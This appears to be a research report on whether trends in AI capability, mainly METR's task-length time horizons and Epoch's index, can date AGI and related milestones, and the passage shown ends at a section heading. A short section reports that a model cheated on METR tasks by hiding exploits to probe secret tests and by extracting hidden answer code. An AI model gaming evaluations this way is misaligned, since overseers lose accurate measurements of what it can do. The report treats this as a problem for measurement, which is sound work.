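# Do trends in AI capability date AGI, superintelligence, mass robotics or cheap physical production?

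## The four milestones and what a trend would need to date them

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the economy. One common method is to extend a capability trend, which is a measured series of AI performance over time, such as test scores or the length of tasks a system can finish, and read off a year. This is a natural approach because AI systems have improved on many such measures at a fairly regular rate, and recently at a faster one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, mentions "tentative" extrapolations of this kind, which suggest that by mid-2028 AI would automate research projects that take several months.

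Forecasters attach dates to at least four milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled professionals. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Robotics at scale means robots doing a large share of the physical work that people now do. Cheap physical production means most manufactured goods costing a small fraction of today's inflation-adjusted price. AGI might lead to the other three within a year or so, as people often assume in conversation, but that is a separate claim and needs evidence other than a trend in test scores.

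### Artificial general intelligence

There is no agreed definition of AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, trace much of the apparent disagreement about dates to forecasters who mean different things by the word. (They add that plenty of disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition.)

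The most exact definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives this definition in its main text, but a footnote has a shorter version, in which the system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote describes a different AGI, because it replaces the 90th-percentile professional with the best human and drops the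 cost limit. The institute asked panelists when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first does.

AI Impacts, which has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, uses two definitions, neither of which excludes physical work. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is a requirement, such as sitting on a jury. Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

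The two milestones, read literally, should nearly coincide, since an occupation is made of tasks. But researchers date the automation of all occupations decades later than the automation of all tasks. The gap is 56 years in the newest survey round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. People may picture physical work when they think of an occupation such as plumbing, and work on a screen when they think of a "task". Even careful readers such as Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, though the survey asks only whether the machines could be built.

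Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, takes another route and names particular tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the question now known as the one about "weakly general" AI. It calls for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from person) at the level of a contest called the Loebner Prize, silver grade;
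- answer at least 90% of a set of Winograd puzzles, which turn on what a pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person could do everything on the "weakly general" list, and a confident, credible statement by the system's developers is enough to settle the question. Metaculus's separate question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), sets a higher bar. It also requires one unified system, but as Sarma and colleagues note, Metaculus's criteria for AGI include a robotics threshold, which the "weakly general" list does not.

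The last definition comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that builds models of AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which it describes both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The second description also covers physical work, such as surgery or violin making.

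| Definition | Bar | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | No |
| High-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts | Better and cheaper than human workers at every task, unaided | Yes, by implication |
| Full automation of labor, AI Impacts | Better and cheaper than human workers in every occupation | Yes, by implication |
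| "Weakly general" AI, Metaculus | Four fixed tests | No |
| "First general" AI, Metaculus | Harder tests on a single system | Yes, a robotics threshold |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts, or able to automate all white-collar work | Depends on which wording one takes |

The choice matters a lot for, say, a system that proves hard theorems, talks fluently and reads exam papers, but goes wrong in any project of several weeks unless a person keeps correcting it. The example is realistic, since *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days.

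The system could well be AGI under the "weakly general" criteria, provided it can also learn the Atari game. The criteria do not require it to plan and carry out work over weeks. The theorems do not help it qualify, because the criteria include no mathematics above school level.

The system almost certainly fails the LEAP definition, because it would have to beat strong engineers, lawyers, managers and scientists, who all run long projects. Some doubt remains because a "task" could be a whole project or one step of it. The system cannot do a scientist's eight-month study as a single task. But if someone cuts the study into 500 small steps, the system might do 460 of them (92%) better than the scientist and pass, even though nobody would trust it to run the study alone. So even this careful definition can't be checked until someone fixes the list of tasks, and the result depends a good deal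 on how long those tasks are.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence, in the sense used here, requires beating the best people by a wide margin. A system that narrowly beats the best human at everything would match top-expert-dominating AI on the second of the two descriptions above, but it would not yet be superintelligent.

A definition of superintelligence has to specify how far it must surpass humans. AI Impacts asks its respondents about machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", and explains "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. An AI accountant that was only as good as a good human accountant would therefore count if it cost a thousandth as much. That would matter enormously for the economy, but it would be cheap AGI rather than superintelligence.

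A more useful yardstick could require AI to exceed the best human in nearly every cognitive field by at least the distance between that person and an ordinary professional. The idea is clear enough, but most fields don't yet have a number for this threshold. Chess is easy to check because players have numerical ratings. Nobody keeps such ratings in law, management or biology, and an exam with a maximum mark cannot show how far one perfect candidate surpasses another.

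### Robots at work and the price of goods

The mass robotics milestone concerns the share of physical work that robots do, but the most widely quoted figure is robot makers' reported sales. To get from sales to that share, we would also need to know how many robots are actually working rather than sitting in laboratories, showrooms or storage.

Companies can sell many robots that together do only a small share of a country's physical work. Suppose, in a made-up example, that companies have sold a million general-purpose robots in a country, and 600,000 of them work. Each runs for 2,000 hours a year and takes two hours to do what a person does in one. Together they do 600 million human hours of work a year, as much as 300,000 full-time employees. If 50 million people in that country have physical jobs, the robots do 0.6% as much work as those people. Even if the number of robots sold doubled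 four times, that figure would stay below 10%.

To make "a large share" checkable, one would list the physical work that people did in a base year, say 2025, and measure what fraction of those hours robots have since taken over. The base year excludes work that machines were already doing, so the work dishwashers had already taken over from people does not count toward this milestone.

The milestone for cheap physical production covers most manufactured goods, so the check has to use the prices of a broad basket, weighted by what people spend. One product is not enough, because televisions or solar panels may become dramatically cheaper while the prices of shoes, bricks and saucepans hardly change.

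A trend for cheap physical production also has to use the whole price. Suppose a chair sells for $100, of which $15 pays for labour in the chair factory. If robots did that labour for free, the chair would still cost $85. For the price to fall to $10, the timber, energy, freight and shop would all have to become much cheaper too. The cost of timber and freight may be largely labour at earlier stages, which robots could also do. But that would require robots in the forest, the sawmill and the lorry, and land and ore must not become scarcer in the meantime. Adjusting for inflation partly hides a general fall in the prices of manufactured goods, because those goods are part of the price index. Counting how many hours someone on an average wage has to work to buy the basket avoids this problem.

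### From a trend to a date

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Extrapolation continues a measured series beyond its last data point, on the assumption that whatever has shaped it so far will keep doing so.

An argument from a trend to an arrival date then has four premises:

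1. The measured quantity tracks the milestone.
2. Its growth continues along the assumed curve.
3. The forecaster knows the threshold, meaning the value of the quantity that amounts to reaching the milestone.
4. Nothing else is required.

A loan with fixed monthly payments meets all four requirements. The outstanding balance is the debt itself, the contract sets how fast it falls, the threshold is zero, and when the balance reaches zero the borrower owes nothing. Anyone can work out the month the loan will be paid off from its last three statements.

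Suppose a woman learns 50 Italian words a week and wants to know when she will be able to negotiate a contract in Italian. Her quick progress lets her predict when she will learn her 3,000th word, but it isn't enough on its own to predict when she will be ready to negotiate. Vocabulary is only loosely related to negotiating ability, she may slow down once the common words run out, nobody knows how many words a negotiation takes, and she also needs grammar, a practised ear and some knowledge of contracts. She might be ready sooner than a cautious teacher thinks.

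Most AI trends fall somewhere between the loan and the Italian lessons, and the four premises can fail separately. Whether a quantity tracks the milestone depends partly on what its designers set out to measure. One proposed definition of AGI scores AI systems on the mental abilities that psychologists test in people. *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a prediction-market question based on that definition, quotes its proposers as saying that they leave out physical abilities and that their measurement is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". A forecaster who uses the score to date mass automation therefore needs separate evidence of how the two are related.

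Growth may turn out slower or faster than the trend. Lifland and colleagues add the condition that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also point out that several of their simple extrapolations leave out how much AI itself would speed up AI research, which would make those dates too late. They also have to choose the shape of the curve, and they continue one series as a straight line and another as an exponential. A series can also end because the best systems get nearly everything on the test right, which leaves scores almost no room to rise. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate in this way within two years of release.

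If a quantity doubles every *D* months and the milestone lies at *k* times today's value, the wait is *D* × log₂(*k*) months. With a doubling time of six months, a threshold of 8 times today's value is three doublings away, or 18 months, and a threshold of 64 times is six doublings away, or three years. An eightfold mistake about the threshold therefore shifts the date by a year and a half. With a doubling time of three months, the same mistake shifts it by only nine months. People who read dates off fast trends can therefore be quite vague about the threshold and still land in roughly the right years, but only if some value of the quantity is enough to reach the milestone.

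The other requirements depend heavily on the definition. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. High-level machine intelligence requires only feasibility, so comparatively little is needed beyond a capability trend. The LEAP definition also requires a commercial product and a limit on its running cost. For robots to do a large share of physical work, people also have to build the machines, power them, repair them and find work for them. For goods in general to become cheap, the same has to happen along most of the supply chain, at falling cost. Trends in AI test scores don't measure how long any of this takes.

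## Trends in test scores and in the length of tasks

The scores reported for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, are a recent example of benchmark saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. No later model can beat either score by more than two points.

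The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", a layer of software that rival developers cannot use, but only 62.7% on the test's neutral set-up, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Depending on the set-up, a forecaster would therefore see scores that are nearly at the maximum or still more than a third of the scale below it. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, says that a saturated score does not prove AGI, because closed, deterministic puzzles are not open-ended like the real world. Astra also gained much less on some other tests. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, it scored 72.6%, against 65.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

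Forecasters therefore prefer measures without a ceiling. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can finish. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has six steps:

1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, now 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
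2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
3. The AI system attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
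5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.
6. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through them. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the system's 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

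*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, this gives 50%. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is much shorter than *h* when the curve is shallow.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It also lists an adjusted 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, which is 9% above the unadjusted value, so the unadjusted value must be about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% horizon and the unadjusted 80% horizon imply a *β* of about 0.6. With that *β*, the curve predicts that Opus 4.6 succeeds on 66% of attempts at four-hour tasks and 22% at 100-hour tasks. But METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the second prediction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

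The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works on its own for 12 hours. Success also varies by task, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that the system has an even chance on each one. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

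### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on item-response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark, the estimates can link an old, easy benchmark to a new, hard one, even when no single model has a useful score on both.

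Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index that covers only mathematics. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a question with *a* = 1, each extra point of *θ* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Epoch AI then rescales *θ* so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, to match the ECI.

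METR's horizon comes from similar statistics, but METR ties ability to an outside quantity, human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the ECI has no such tie, which lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks but makes the index harder to interpret. The ECI is therefore harder to use for dating milestones. A forecaster can argue about whether a system that finishes month-long tasks is close to AGI, but can't argue in the same way about whether AGI begins at an ECI of 175 or 220 unless someone first connects the index to something else.

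### How fast the horizons have grown

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR published new estimates from a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026).

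| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The doubling time depends on the start date. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019 (using the old estimates for models from before 2023), 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks. The old suite gave 165 days for the period since 2023, so changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a month, although the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Switching to them lowered the estimated horizons of two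 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and on the same day warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

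METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes both figures from the news site The Information. Because they are second-hand, they deserve less confidence than the January table, but they are the only figures here from a suite with much longer tasks.

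### From the trend to a date

The formula in the previous section turns a threshold and a doubling time into a date. Forecasters might try a threshold of 167 working hours, about a month of full-time work, or 2,000 hours, about a year.

Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, 167 hours is a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. At 89 days per doubling that takes 338 days, which leads from early February 2026 to January 2027. At 196 days it takes 745 days and leads to February 2028. A threshold of 2,000 hours needs 7.4 doublings. The 80% horizon starts about ten times lower, so it needs 3.4 more doublings to reach the same threshold. (METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have very similar trends, so the same doubling times can serve for both.)

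| Success rate and starting value | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 12 h | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 50%, 12 h | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 80%, 1 h 10 min | 89 days | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 80%, 1 h 10 min | 196 days | December 2029 | November 2031 |

All eight dates are based on one model from one series, yet they span almost five years. Some of the difference comes from the task length (a month or a year) and success rate (50% or 80%) that forecasters require, and some from how much of the past they consider relevant.

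No study validates either threshold. Nobody has shown that a system that finishes half of all month-long software tasks can do a software engineer's job, let alone nearly all non-physical work. The doubling times were also calculated before the March correction, but this probably matters much less. Lowering only the last horizon in a two-year series by the full 20% would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

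If the November reading of 40 hours for Astra is right, its horizon is 3.3 times that of Opus 4.6, which came out 210 days earlier. That is one doubling every four months. Under the 89-day trend, the horizon would have been about 62 hours in early September, and under the 196-day trend about 25. In doublings per year, the observed rate is closer to the 89-day trend than to the seven-month trend that most people quoted in 2025. If the horizon keeps growing from 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in April 2027 and 2,000 hours in May 2028, at a 50% success rate. The comparison between the two models is rough because METR changed its task suite between the measurements, and an earlier change of suite changed GPT-5's measured horizon by more than half.

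### What the horizon leaves uncertain

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only 5 of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 essay, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons that year. With so few tasks, a few results can change the estimated horizon. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few optimisation problems in machine-learning research that Opus 4.6 does very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

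The task lengths are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, so the best models' measured horizons are probably too long. A statistical correction for this lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes if the public tasks are also dropped. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

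Because METR fits a logistic curve to the results, a model can do better on short tasks and get a shorter 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

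All this matters less for dates than one might expect, if the doubling time is right. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours adds 1.2 doublings, which delays each of the 50% dates above by about three and a half months on the fast trend and seven and a half on the slow one. METR (2026), a note by one of the metric's main authors, makes the same point: the slope of the trend matters more than the exact horizon of any one model, and tasks that range in length by a factor of about 10,000 determine the slope reasonably well. This is a fair defence, but errors that mainly affect the long tasks would also distort the recent slope, because only recent models can do those tasks. The note concedes this when it says METR might be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

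Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how hard each task is for AI systems and comparing it with the time humans take. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They accept that METR's series has grown exponentially but worry that difficulty might level off again or rise steeply beyond the longest existing tasks. The extrapolation above runs from 12 hours to 167 and 2,000 hours, so most of it covers a range where nobody has checked how difficulty changes with task length.

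#### Cheating

A model can sometimes pass a task by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct harness, a standard set-up for letting a model use tools. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such runs.

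It is not obvious how METR should score runs in which a model cheats. If METR counts them as successes, the time horizon includes work the model did not do, but if it counts them as failures, the horizon may leave out tasks the model could have done honestly. METR can also reclassify only the cheating it finds, and this weakness becomes more serious as models get better at finding loopholes.

#### Other kinds of work

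METR's suite covers a narrow part of non-physical work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models are poor at perceiving what is on the screen.

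If computer use improved at the same pace as software, a gap of 40 to 100 times would equal 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. That is a lag of 16 to 19 months at 89 days per doubling, or about three to three and a half years at 196 days. AGI as defined here must be able to do nearly all non-physical work, so its date depends on the slowest important domain, and a forecast from software horizons alone will be too early by roughly this lag. The gap could close faster, since companies can train models specifically on the tasks where they lag.

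In some domains, the time a task takes people may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for AI. In tests of understanding video, METR found little correlation between that time and whether AI succeeded. In an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs, the price clients paid did not predict success either, though one would expect price to rise with the hours involved. METR has no explanation for that result.

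#### Clean tasks

Tasks in the suite are self-contained and clearly specified, and they can be scored automatically. Most jobs require people to work with colleagues, remember earlier events and meet expectations nobody has written down. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a new hire about two hours. An employee who already knows the code would need less time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human sample is small and biased towards METR's peers.

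The November report seems to confirm the difference. In it, Faisal writes that the models that finish week-long tasks still do worse than people on work that requires judgement and has no checkable answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research work are much shorter and have grown more slowly. His argument is discussed in a later section.

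Many jobs, such as running a payroll, also need more than 80% reliability. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend from a lower starting point, but it has not been able to check this.

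### The shape of the curve

Everything so far assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that first looks exponential, then straight, then flat, to data from 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025, several months before the analysis. Their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning keeps this finding and replaces the question in the title with a firm claim, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

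The comparison between the two curves depends heavily on how error is measured. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fit their sigmoid by minimising squared error in the horizon itself, so a 10% error for a model with a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as for one with a 4-minute horizon. Their curve therefore mostly reflects the last few models. They report a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two methods optimise different things. They also say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

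New models soon contradicted the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. On METR's old suite, the best horizons were 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 minutes in August, so an inflection in June implies a ceiling between three and five hours. METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, eleven days after the date on the preprint. The change of suite cannot explain this, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the episode to argue that every exponential eventually bends, but there is no reason for it to bend just when someone analyses it. METR had rejected sigmoid fits because tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings while a series still looks exponential.

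Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats AI capability as the product of two technologies: the base language model and "reasoning", the training that gets a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Each follows its own sigmoid, with an inflection in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as each component levels off, until it is flat. On this view, the past trend looked smooth because a new technology arrived as gains from the old one were slowing, and METR's trend will continue only if another technology as important as reasoning arrives.

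This two-part model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026, then falls below it. Continuing that trend from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at just under three hours, gives roughly eight hours by Astra's release. The work week reported for Astra is about five times that. So this model's dates were wrong too, but its main idea could still be right if something other than reasoning has since become the main source of progress, or if reasoning had more room to improve.

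#### Evidence that growth has sped up

Epoch AI tested eight curve shapes on four measures by fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted the following months. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index), progress since 2023 was clearly too fast to fit a single steady trend. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent training at that kind of work.

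A jump to a steeper line and growth that keeps getting faster lead to very different forecasts. Epoch AI found that several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the jump, so it could not settle on a growth rate. It also warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicts that the fast pace will end in 2026 or 2027, because trial-and-error training will by then take up a sizable fraction of computing budgets and will no longer be able to grow faster than the rest.

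Another argument for acceleration does not depend on curve fitting. Given enough time, a person can finish a task of practically any length by noticing mistakes and correcting them. AGI could presumably do the same, in which case its time horizon would be infinite. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so if AGI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR calls this a good argument, but the argument gives no date for the start of the acceleration. A system could also meet this report's definition of AGI with a very long but finite horizon.

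The date depends heavily on the amount of acceleration. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. If each takes 5% less time, they need 72 months. Starting from September 2026, the doublings would end in 2029 in the first case and 2032 in the second. METR reports that changing the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

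The November figures do not show whether the doubling time is changing. Their doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that METR found in January for the period since 2024, so there is no sign that doublings are getting shorter. There is little sign of a slowdown either, because 110 days per doubling is a tenfold increase per year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* gave at the start of 2026. The measurements are also too coarse to detect the accelerations in the example above. By the third doubling, the 10% and 5% cases would differ by only ten days, whereas METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days.

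## Trials and field studies of AI at work

If AI systems can finish tasks that take a person a week, people who use them should get much more done. Researchers have checked this with randomized trials and with records from companies and code-sharing sites. The results help show whether rising test scores mean AI can do more of a whole job, or only more of the tasks that are easy to put in a test.

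### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known trial, now dated, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, for which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests from a software project, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. The projects were large and about ten years old, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. For AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

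The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks and used newer tools, including agents that work through a task by themselves. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since the intervals for the change in task time run from −38% to +9% for the returning developers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones.

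METR doesn't trust these figures much and thinks they are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

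Even a few missing tasks of this kind can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, AI appears to save 10% of the time, when it saves 35% over all ten. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer it as a best guess.

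People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI to do things that were not worth the effort before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

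Some evidence suggests that even the value estimates are too high. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions, and in the two cases where METR could look at the resulting work, it was confident that they had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unusual. Nobody has measured how fast the respondents actually work, and METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that compared self-reports with measurements for the same people. The size of the exaggeration in 2026 is therefore unknown. The same problem affects Anthropic's surveys of its staff, which the next section covers.

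### From code to software that people use

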